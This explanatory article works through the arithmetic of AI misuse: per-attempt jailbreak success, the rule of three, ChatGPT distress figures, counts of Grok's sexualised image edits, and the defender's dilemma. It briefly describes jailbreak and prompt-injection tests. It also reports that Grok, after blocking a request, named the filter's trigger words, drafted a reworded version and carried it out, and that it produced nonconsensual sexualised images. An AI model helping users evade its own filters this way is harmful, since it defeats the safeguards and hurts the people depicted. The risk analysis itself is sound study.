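# How small chances of AI misuse add up across millions of users and repeated attempts

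## From one request to a whole population: the basic arithmetic

Companies that offer AI systems to the public try to keep them from helping anyone do serious harm, such as building a weapon, breaking into a computer network or defrauding someone. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, ban accounts and sometimes check identities. These safeguards do not stop every harmful request. How much harm gets past them depends on how likely each request is to succeed and how many requests people make.

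A failure rate that sounds negligible can still produce many failures when a system has many users. A system that answers safely 99.9999% of the time fails once in a million answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people sent OpenAI's chatbot 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025 on its consumer plans alone. With that much traffic, a hypothetical failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,600 failures a day.

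A year earlier, users had been sending 451 million messages a day, so a constant failure rate would have produced almost six times as many failures after twelve months. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, gives 1.2 billion weekly users. By December, ChatGPT had passed that number and had more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If today's users each send as many messages as users did in July 2025, they send more than four billion a day in total, though that is an extrapolation.

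### What counts as a success

Studies of attacks mostly count successes, meaning cases where the system fails and someone seeking harmful help gets it. Meaningful assistance is help from an AI system that makes a harmful act more likely to succeed than it would be without the system. A harmful request is one whose full answer would give meaningful assistance. An attempt is a single try at getting such an answer, and the per-attempt success probability, *p*, is the chance that one harmful request gets a useful harmful answer. An attempt may be a plain question, or it may use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped, for instance by presenting the request as part of a piece of fiction.

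A provider sees accounts, which do not match one to one with actors, the people or groups who use them. An actor may hold several accounts, and a banned actor may come back under a new one.

A model can answer a harmful request without giving any useful help, so the share of requests it doesn't refuse can be far higher than the share that succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and put them to three small models that anyone can download. In 144 of the 150 combinations of request and model (96%), at least one answer contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The researchers then had another model grade the answers for how specific and convincing they were, and only 4 of the 150 passed (2.7%). Of 50 answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the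 request back into English. Nobody had independently checked the grading model for this use, so the 2.7% is uncertain, but using 96% as *p* would still count many useless answers as assistance.

### Two totals from one probability

Take *n* attempts, each with the same success probability *p*. The expected number of successes is the average count that one would see over many repetitions of the same situation, and it is

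*n* × *p*, or *np* for short.

This is because each attempt adds *p* to the expected number. If the probabilities differ between attempts, the expected number is their sum, whether or not the attempts influence one another.

The chance of at least one success takes a little more work. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. What remains is the chance that at least one succeeds:

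1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For small *p*, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718, so it depends almost entirely on *np*. With *p* at one in a million, the two totals grow as follows.

| Attempts (*n*) | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

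In the row for one million attempts, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but a success is not certain. There is a 37% chance of no successes. The average is still one because there is also a 26% chance of two or more.

When *np* is well below one, the expected number of successes and the chance of at least one success are almost equal, so it hardly matters which a person quotes. Above one, they diverge. At ten million attempts, the expected number is ten and the chance of at least one success is already near 100%. A hundred times as many attempts would raise the expected number to a thousand but leave the chance practically unchanged. The expected number is therefore the useful total for a harm that happens often and to one victim at a time, such as fraud. If a single occurrence would be a catastrophe, most people want to know the chance of at least one.

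Unlike the expected number, the chance of at least one success depends on whether the attempts are independent. If all million attempts in the table shared a single cause and succeeded or failed together, the expected number would still be one, but the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to one in a million.

### Many people once, or one person many times

The formula gives the same result whether the *n* attempts come from a million people trying once each or one person trying a million times. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to repeated attempts at a single request: if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. Papers on jailbreaks call this probability the attack success rate within *k* attempts, or ASR@k.

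Suppose *p* is one in 10,000 and a service receives a million harmful requests. If they come from a million people with one attempt each, each person has a 0.01% chance of success, and on average 100 people get what they asked for. If they come from 100 people with 10,000 attempts each, the expected number of successes is again 100, but each person has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so on average 63 people get an answer, some of them more than once. Fewer people have the material in the second case, but they kept trying after thousands of refusals, and it is reasonable to suspect that a larger share of them mean to use it.

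The formula leaves out other differences between repeated attempts by one person and attempts spread across many people. A persistent attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the request, so the hundredth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. Once the attacker has one useful answer, a second answer to the same question may add little. Thousands of refused requests from one account also give the provider something to notice, whereas a single bad request from each of a million accounts does not. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that their own example may not hold for attackers who adapt or for requests of unequal difficulty.

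### Out of how many?

A system's safety rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all messages or only over harmful requests. Traffic in June 2025 was about 2.6 billion messages a day. If, again with made-up rates, one message in 10,000 is a harmful request and the system gives a useful harmful answer to 1% of those, there are 260,000 harmful requests a day and 2,600 of them succeed. The system is then safe for 99.9999% of all messages, the same figure as before, but for 99% of harmful requests.

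A third option is to calculate the failure rate per person. If the 260,000 requests come from 26,000 people who try ten times each, each person has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of succeeding at least once, and about 2,500 people a day succeed. A developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.0001%, 1% or 9.6%, depending on the denominator.

The rate over all messages is the least informative about safeguards because ordinary traffic dilutes it. If ten times as many people asked for recipes, this rate would improve even if the system handled requests for weapons exactly as before. The rate per harmful request is the one that describes the safeguards and that a test can measure. The rate per person comes closest to measuring harm, provided that it counts only people with harmful intent. Intent is hard to establish because a novelist, a security researcher and a would-be attacker may all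 type the same sentence, and the provider sees only their accounts.

Even in a laboratory, where the experimenters write every request, a success rate per request can be mistaken for one per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues put each of their 50 requests to the model Llama 2-7B 100 times, without any jailbreak. By their stricter grading, half of the requests drew a useful harmful answer at least once. That 50% could come from as few as 25 passing answers out of 5,000, or 0.5% of attempts. The true share may be much higher, but it can't be worked out from the 50% alone. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a best-of-100 result is not an estimate of *p*.

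### What a clean test can show

Developers usually estimate *p* by testing, and for the most dangerous requests the hoped-for result is no successes at all. It is tempting to read this as a probability of zero. Medicine has long had the same problem with operations that have not yet gone wrong and drugs whose rare side effects have not yet appeared, and it has a standard answer, the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons in particular, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

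The rule comes from solving the earlier formula for *p*. If each test succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n*, which statisticians round to 3/*n*. At any higher *p*, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* serves as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

A developer who sends 1,000 harmful requests and gets no useful harmful answer can therefore put the upper bound at 3/1,000, or 0.3%. On the imagined traffic of 260,000 harmful requests a day, a system at that bound would give useful harmful answers to 780 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need to send three million requests and still get no useful harmful answer. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points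 out for the age and sex of patients, but *n* is then only the size of the subgroup. If the 1,000 tests cover ten kinds of harm with 100 requests each, the bound for any one kind is 3%.

However, an upper bound is a poor estimate. The 780 daily successes are the most that the test leaves plausible, and the true number may be zero. The same drug-safety review notes that when 3/*n* is treated as the actual frequency, a side effect that nobody has seen can be listed as more common than it really is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% bound in further calculations for the sake of caution may backfire. They prefer to start with an explicit estimate based on everything else known about the risk, then revise it with the test data. This is also good advice for AI misuse, where a forecast may multiply several such quantities,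 and using a cautious bound for each can make the result implausibly high.

A public challenge in 2026 provides real data for the rule. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak secrets. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. The same arithmetic applies as when people try to get harmful advice from a chatbot. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who described the challenge on his blog, 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none of them got the secret.

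Three divided by 6,000 gives an upper bound of 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, someone who made 2,000 further attempts would have a 63% chance of extracting the secret. Counting participants instead of attempts gives a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15% per person. This may be the better figure, since participants averaged three attempts each and a person's third email is probably a variation on the first two. Willison took the result as a sign that such attacks have become much harder, but he wrote that 6,000 failures give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He would not yet trust such a system where a leak could do irreversible damage. A larger sample would not remove this concern, because the rule of three only bounds the success rate of attempts like those in the sample, and volunteers who email a stranger's assistant for fun are not a random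 sample of the people who might attack it in earnest.

The rule applies to independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical trials, adds that any count of zero should prompt the question of how thorough the detection methods were. For an AI system, the event is a useful harmful answer, and a grader that misses some of these answers can report none when the system in fact gave some.

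### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The simple multiplication assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success. In practice, some requests almost never get an answer while others nearly always do, and people differ just as widely in intent, skill and persistence. Statisticians call these differences heterogeneity. Multiplying the number of attempts by *p* still gives the correct expected number of successes, as long as *p* is the true average over the attempts people actually make. But that average isn't enough to calculate a particular person's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, which depends on the person and the request.

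The formula for at least one success also assumes that attempts are independent. They are dependent if their successes share a cause, such as a published jailbreak that thousands of people copy.

Finally, both totals assume that the number of attempts is fixed in advance, but real people decide as they go. One person gives up after the first refusal, another stops after getting an answer, and a third opens a new account after a ban and starts again. Some safeguards work by reducing the number of attempts. A ban, for example, lowers *n* for as long as the actor stays away, but doesn't change *p*.

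## Turning shares into counts: ChatGPT's distress figures and Grok's image edits

Two published measurements show how a percentage translates into a number of people or images, and how useful that number is. The first, from OpenAI, concerns vulnerable users rather than misuse, but it is useful here because developers rarely publish per-user rates. The second is a set of outside estimates of how many sexualised images Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X around New Year 2026.

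### A million people a week

The user-level rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a 27 October post about changes to how ChatGPT answers people in distress. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy (2025). The third column below shows OpenAI's rates multiplied by that number.

| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
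|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the third column can't be added up.

In every row, the share of users is several times the share of messages. A person enters the weekly user count after a single message or conversation that shows signs of distress, but most of their messages that week may be about other things. If 10,000 users each send 26 messages in a week, the average in July 2025, then at OpenAI's rates for psychosis and mania, seven users and 26 of the 260,000 messages show signs. That is nearly four messages for each of the seven users. If the 26 messages had come from 26 different people, the user share would have been 0.26% instead of 0.07%, with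 the same message share.

The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI used two definitions. It counted users only if their conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The wider definition raises the message share and makes the gap between the two rates look smaller than it would otherwise be. (Anthropic's reports on its AI agents raise the choice of unit again.)

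A weekly figure of 1.2 million people isn't enough to work out a yearly total, because some people may be counted in more than one week. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people were in distress every week, and about 62 million if nobody was counted twice. The true number must lie somewhere between.

Rare signs are also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, equal to two-thirds of the 1.2 million estimate. Missed cases would make the count too low. OpenAI gives no rate for either kind of error and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

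Later counts have mostly updated the number of users but kept the same share. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the 0.15% from 2025 by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. With the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the result would be 1.8 million. This assumes that the hundreds of millions of people who have joined since the share was measured are in distress as often as earlier users were, which nobody has shown.

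### Why the test failures cannot be scaled up

The 1.2 million figure counts people for whom a good answer matters a great deal, not people whom ChatGPT failed, and many of them may have got help. Counting the failures requires knowing how often the model answers such people badly, and OpenAI's post seems to offer that rate. In more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. If the remaining 9% applied to the 1.2 million, the model would have answered 108,000 people badly.

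That figure has no basis, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement published the same day, describes similar tests using cases that existing models had handled badly. OpenAI warns in both documents that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rates also vary with the choice of cases. In the supplement, the updated model produced forbidden content in 6.7% of the test cases on self-harm intent and 11% of those on self-harm instructions. Scaling up those rates in the same way would give 80,000 or 132,000 people.

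The units don't match either. OpenAI's test graded the model's replies, whereas the 1.2 million are people, each of whom may receive dozens of replies in a week. A reply also counts as a failure if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, even if it harms no one.

Calculating the number of failures requires the failure rate in real conversations. OpenAI estimates that this rate fell by 65% for self-harm and suicide, but it doesn't publish the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. Across 1.2 million replies, the first would leave 42,000 failures and the second would leave 420.

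A hard test is better suited to comparing two versions of a model, though it can overstate the improvement even when it correctly shows which version is better. On the suicide test, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%, which is close to the 65% that OpenAI estimates for real traffic. The other two tests showed larger improvements than OpenAI's estimates. Failures fell by 89% on the test for psychosis and mania, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic, and by 94% on the test for emotional reliance, compared with about 80%.

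OpenAI has since reported that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failure, a conversation with 40 replies would have a 33% chance of containing at least one failure. But a conversation that has gone wrong once may well go wrong again, so failures probably aren't independent, and the share of conversations with a failure could be much lower.

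### Three million images in eleven days

In December 2025, any X user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's public account for an altered version, which Grok posted publicly. Late that month, large numbers of users began asking for pictures of women and children with their clothes removed or replaced by bikinis.

The largest estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI classifier, it labelled 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised and found that 101 (about 0.5% of the sample) were sexualised images of people who appeared to be children.

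The Center drew its sample from 4,621,335 posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*. Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 images on X. Multiplying the two counts by this ratio gives the published totals of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appeared to show children.

Both totals look precise to the last image, but a different random sample would have given different ones. If a sample of *n* images contains a share *s* of some class, the true share lies, with 95% confidence, within about

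1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

of *s*. For sexualised images as a whole, the margin is 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images. The estimate of three million is therefore good to about 1%, as far as sampling goes.

For a rare class, 1 − *s* is almost 1, so the formula gives a margin on the count of about twice its square root. The square root of 101 is about 10, so the researchers could easily have found 81 such images or 121. The margin is therefore roughly 20% either way, and the scaled-up estimate runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The same 20,000 images produced one estimate that is twenty times as precise, in relative terms, as the other, because precision depends on how many examples of the class turn up in the sample. To get the margin for the rare class down to 1%, the Center would have had to find about 38,000 examples. At this rate, that would take a sample of 7.6 million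 images, more than Grok had posted.

Dividing a rare class further widens the margin of error again. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of apparent children were still publicly accessible in posts on X. Scaling up that count suggests about 6,700 accessible images, give or take 36%. Even if the sample had contained no images of apparent children, the rule of three would have allowed for nearly 700 on the platform.

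### What the three million includes

Classifier error is a bigger worry than sampling error for the larger total. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for its classifier, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier flags. The true count equals the flagged count multiplied by precision and divided by recall, so the errors cancel out when the two are equal. But an F1 of 95% could also mean perfect recall and a precision of about 90%, or the reverse. In those cases the true total would be 2.7 million or 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the one from sampling.

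For the images of apparent children, people checked by eye whether the person was clearly under 18. This removed most false alarms but didn't recover images that the automated step had missed, so errors at this stage probably made the count too low.

Two other measurements show that definitions matter even more. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), searched its own sample for people in what it called minimal attire.

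| Source | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual situations, underwear, swimwear or similar, or images with sexual fluids | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January, scaled to 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
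| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |

Conger and colleagues examined 26 times as many images as the Center did, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the 1.2 million difference between their totals. The reporters counted only women, over nine days, and describe their estimate as conservative. The Center also counted men and children, over eleven days, and its definition covers any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear.

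Definitions matter even more for the rare class, images of children. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 0.5%. But it included children in any clothing and relied on an AI model from Google to judge their age. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also gave more than four million links to the Canadian Center for Child Protection, which found 65 sexualised or exploitative images of children, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*. The Canadian group made spot checks, not a full count, so the 65 confirmed cases are a minimum and don't contradict the estimate of 23,000.

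None of these totals is a count of victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so it couldn't tell whether the people shown had consented, whether a photograph was already sexualised, or whether Grok had edited a photograph rather than generating a person from a written description. One person may also appear in hundreds of images.

The Center sampled images that Grok had posted, so the 65% is a share of those images, not a success rate for harmful requests. Refused requests produce no image, so the sample would not have shown it if Grok had refused half of all requests for sexualised pictures. The 65% reflects what people were using the feature for as much as how well the safeguards worked.

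### Volume and ease of use

Other evidence also suggests that the safeguards stopped little. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, reports that Grok produced the images in response to simple, direct requests, so users didn't have to circumvent anything. Of the posts that mentioned Grok's account, 95% were replies to other people's posts. Someone who saw a photograph could ask for an altered version in a reply, without finding a specialised website, installing software or learning a jailbreak.

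The main change at the turn of the year was in the number of requests. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Using data collected by an analytics company, Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then on, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. A filter that stopped nine out of ten images would still have let through more than 440,000, which is more than Grok posted in the nine days before the surge.

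None of the three estimates counts users, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the image tools were free on X with daily limits, so half a million images a day are very unlikely to have come from only a few accounts. The reporters also compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. On the Times estimate, Grok's account posted that many sexualised images about every five hours, though a video and a still picture are not equivalent.

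Grok's total thus came from many casual users who needed little skill or determination. For Grok's images, as for fraud, the total that matters is the expected number of successes. The worry with a biological attack is instead a few capable people among millions of harmless users.

### What the restrictions changed

Around January 9th, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of attempts. In mid-January, it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, a change meant to reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

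AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the first change and virtually all of them afterwards. It also found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. If subscribers had kept making images at their old rate, the two reductions together would have left about 4% of the earlier number of such images. That figure is an estimate, and it would be too low if people subscribed in order to continue.

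Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. More importantly, the limits on the X account did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly. If users moved to the app, the public count would fall more than the number of images made.

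According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in February, even after telling it that the people shown did not consent. By October, xAI had barred British users of the standalone Grok service from generating pornographic content. Ofcom, the British regulator, had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

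Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok in November 2026, citing the Center's estimates. X's safety team replied that people who had tried to make such material with Grok Imagine, the image tool, had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". This is hard to reconcile with what AI Forensics observed on X in December, though the later restrictions may have made some circumvention necessary. According to Virginia's complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, Grok blocked some of the investigators' requests but carried out very similar ones after they were reworded. When the investigators asked why it had blocked a request, Grok named the words that had triggered the filter, drafted a new version and carried it out when told to.

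## The Brighton bomb and the claim that an attacker needs only one success

When Grok blocked one of the Virginia investigators' requests, they reworded it and tried again, losing only a little time. Many writers on security think that being able to fail and try again gives attackers a lasting advantage over defenders. The best-known statement of this idea comes from a terrorist group.

At 2:54 a.m. on 12 October 1984, a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and many of her cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party's annual conference. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had planted it to assassinate her. The explosion killed five people and injured more than thirty, but Thatcher was unhurt.

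The IRA claimed responsibility that morning. Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton* reports that the group's statement admitted to bad luck but warned the government that "we only have to be lucky once", whereas "you will have to be lucky always". The formula for the chance of at least one success expresses the same idea. If each plot had a 10% chance of killing Thatcher and the plots were independent, at least one of 20 would have an 88% chance of succeeding.

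### The defender's dilemma

Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, made the same point about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Ninth Public Hearing* (2004) that defenders "have to be right 100 percent of the time" while terrorists "only have to succeed once". She concluded that protecting targets was not enough and that the United States had to go after the terrorists themselves.

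Computer security specialists call this idea the defender's dilemma. Libicki, Ablon and Webb used the phrase as the title of a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc had already given it a section in *Writing Secure Code*, a 2002 Microsoft Press manual for programmers. One of the section's four principles is that the defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The police in Brighton had this problem. A dog and its handler searched rooms on the first floor, where Thatcher was staying, but the bomb was behind a bath panel on the sixth.

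Another of the manual's principles is that defenders can prepare only for known attacks, while attackers can look for unknown weaknesses. The reviewer in IEEE's *Writing Secure Code* rejected this and blamed the lack of a "design basis", an engineering term for a prior account of what a system has to withstand. This objection is weaker for a chatbot, because it accepts any text a user can type and nobody can list in advance all that it must withstand.

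*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders, partly because an attacker needs only one successful exploit. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagines a defender's AI that has found and closed a million likely ways into a system. The attacker's weaker AI has found only a thousand, but the attacker can get in if any of those is missing from the defender's million. Even if the defender had a 99.9% chance of having closed each of the thousand, the attacker would have a 63% chance of finding at least one open.

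The argument assumes that attempts require few resources, failure does the attacker little harm, one success is decisive, and the defender therefore has to stop every attempt.

Attempts took the IRA a lot of work. Its members scouted the party conferences of 1982 and 1983, and the bomber had to stay at the hotel for three nights and then hope that the device would go undiscovered for more than three weeks. Guido (2014) disputes the defender's dilemma in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, on the grounds that hackers have limited resources and must favour the methods that work in the most situations. A request to a chatbot, however, may take less than a minute to write, so in this respect the IRA's warning applies better to AI misuse than to the IRA's own attacks.

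### The intruder's dilemma

Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed the argument. The defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding, even though the intruder may need to exploit only one computer to compromise a whole company. The chance of discovery rises as the intruder spreads to more computers.

This reply relies on attacks having several steps. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) calls the sequence a kill chain. The intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one.

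Suppose an attack has ten steps and the intruder has a 90% chance of passing each one unseen. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The defender misses nine out of ten intruders at each step but catches about two-thirds of them overall.

Small changes in the detection rate make a large difference. An intruder with a 99% chance of evading each detector has a 90% chance of passing all ten, but at 80% per detector the chance is only 11%. These figures assume that the detectors work independently. If the intruders who evade one detector also evade all the others, ten detectors are no better than one, and with a 10% detection rate, 90% of intruders get through.

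Some attacks have hardly any steps. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers read other users' private information on ordinary websites with few defences to get past. Bejtlich also cautions that detection depends on how much of the network the defender can see, which the security team often can't control.

AI developers likewise use several layers of safeguards against misuse, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, a 2026 paper on AI agents (which carry out tasks using software tools), argues that layering favours the defender, because an attacker normally has to get through every layer, while the defender can strengthen any one of them. But it notes that a layer meant to block an action has to block every equivalent way of carrying it out. The defender's dilemma can therefore return within a single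 layer.

*Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* goes further and calls the dilemma a misconception. It argues that defenders know their own systems and can create choke points and leave attackers fewer openings.

However, many steps do not stop an attacker who can start again with no penalty. If the intruder with a 35% chance starts over after each detection, the chance of getting through at least once in five tries is 88%. Securosis' *Making Bets*, which agrees with most of what Bejtlich writes, concedes that a persistent attacker will still succeed. Extra steps make each try less likely to succeed, but they lower the chance of eventual success only if something limits the number of tries.

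### When each failure carries a risk

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*. After each failed try, there is a chance *c* that someone catches the attacker, which ends the attempts for good. Otherwise, the attacker tries again in the same position as before. The chance of eventual success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding on the first try plus the chance of failing, escaping and succeeding later:

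*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*S*.

Solving this for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *c* − *pc*).

With *p* at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of capture after a failed try (*c*) | Chance of eventual success (*S*) | Average number of tries before success or capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 |

The IRA's warning corresponds to the top row. When *c* is zero, an attacker who keeps trying always succeeds eventually, however small *p* is, and better safeguards only make it take longer. When *c* is above zero and both probabilities are small, *S* depends almost entirely on their ratio. If *p* and *c* are both one in 10,000, the attacker's chance is again 50%. If both start at 1%, a defender can reduce *S* to 9% by either raising *c* to 10% or cutting *p* to 0.1%.

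Lohn makes the same point without a formula. Attackers who make more attempts are more likely to be discovered, and a discovery can help defenders trace an attack to its source and prevent the next one.

The formula assumes that *p* and *c* stay constant and that the attacker never gives up. But an attacker may learn from failures, which raises *p*, and a suspicious defender may watch more closely, which raises *c*. The risk of capture may also deter people from trying at all, since someone with a 50% chance of success in the table also has a 50% chance of getting caught first.

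An attacker's attempts can expose him, as they did Patrick Magee, the Brighton bomber. In 1983, he was part of a plan to bomb a Lancashire pub that was popular with soldiers. An informer told the police, and Magee withdrew to Dublin after noticing he was being watched. The Brighton bomb exploded, but Magee had left evidence at the hotel. Police had found a cache of similar timers, and the delay on them suggested that the bomber had set the device on 17 September. A hotel registration card from that time had a false name and Magee's palm print on it.

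In June 1985, police arrested Magee and four other IRA members, who were planning to set off sixteen bombs in two weeks, mainly in seaside resorts. One bomb was already in a London hotel, but police found it in time using a list that one of the five was carrying. The IRA never killed Thatcher. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* suggests that, from the IRA's point of view, the Brighton operation could count as a bungled failure, except as a warning.

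But an organisation can outlast the capture of its members. The IRA chose Magee as the bomb maker for Brighton after police had arrested two members of its unit in England. An individual bomber was therefore much more likely to be stopped than the IRA as a whole.

The same is true of unconnected attackers. If 30 people each have an independent 9% chance of eventual success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Capturing an attacker limits what that person can do but doesn't stop the others from trying.

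Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. Two days after the Brighton bombing, The Sunday Times (1984) reported evidence of a major security breakdown, saying firm intelligence had suggested that the IRA was planning an attack in Britain.

Magee's case isn't enough to estimate *c* for terrorists in general, and even a long list of foiled plots would be an uncertain guide. Police can count the plots they stop, but they may never hear of those the plotters abandoned. Leaving these out makes plotters look more likely to be caught than they are.

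### Bans, identity checks and downloadable models

A chatbot's refusal doesn't put the user at risk unless the provider notices it and acts. Capture in the formula corresponds to anything that ends the actor's attempts, such as a lasting ban, an identity check they can't pass, or a police referral that leads to an arrest.

A ban often doesn't stop an attacker permanently. Suppose a provider bans 10% of attackers after each failed request, but 95% of those banned come back under new accounts. The effective *c* is then 0.5%. With *p* at 1%, the chance of eventual success is 67%, compared with 9% if every ban were permanent, although each return takes the attacker time.

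Identity checks can make bans more effective because a banned person then needs someone else's identity to return. Police referrals mean an attacker risks more than losing access. But a provider can't keep raising *c* without also banning or reporting harmless users whose requests resemble an attacker's.

When new accounts are free and anonymous, *c* is close to zero. It is even lower when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because the developer sees none of the failed requests and has no account to ban. According to slides published by the California State Assembly, developers have repeatedly patched closed models, which they control, after testers got dangerous material out of them. They cannot patch downloadable models in the same way.

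Some downloadable systems don't require repeated attempts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most biological design tools, which do tasks such as designing proteins, are open-source and lack guardrails. With no guardrails to get past, *p* depends on whether the tool can do the job and whether the user knows how to use it.

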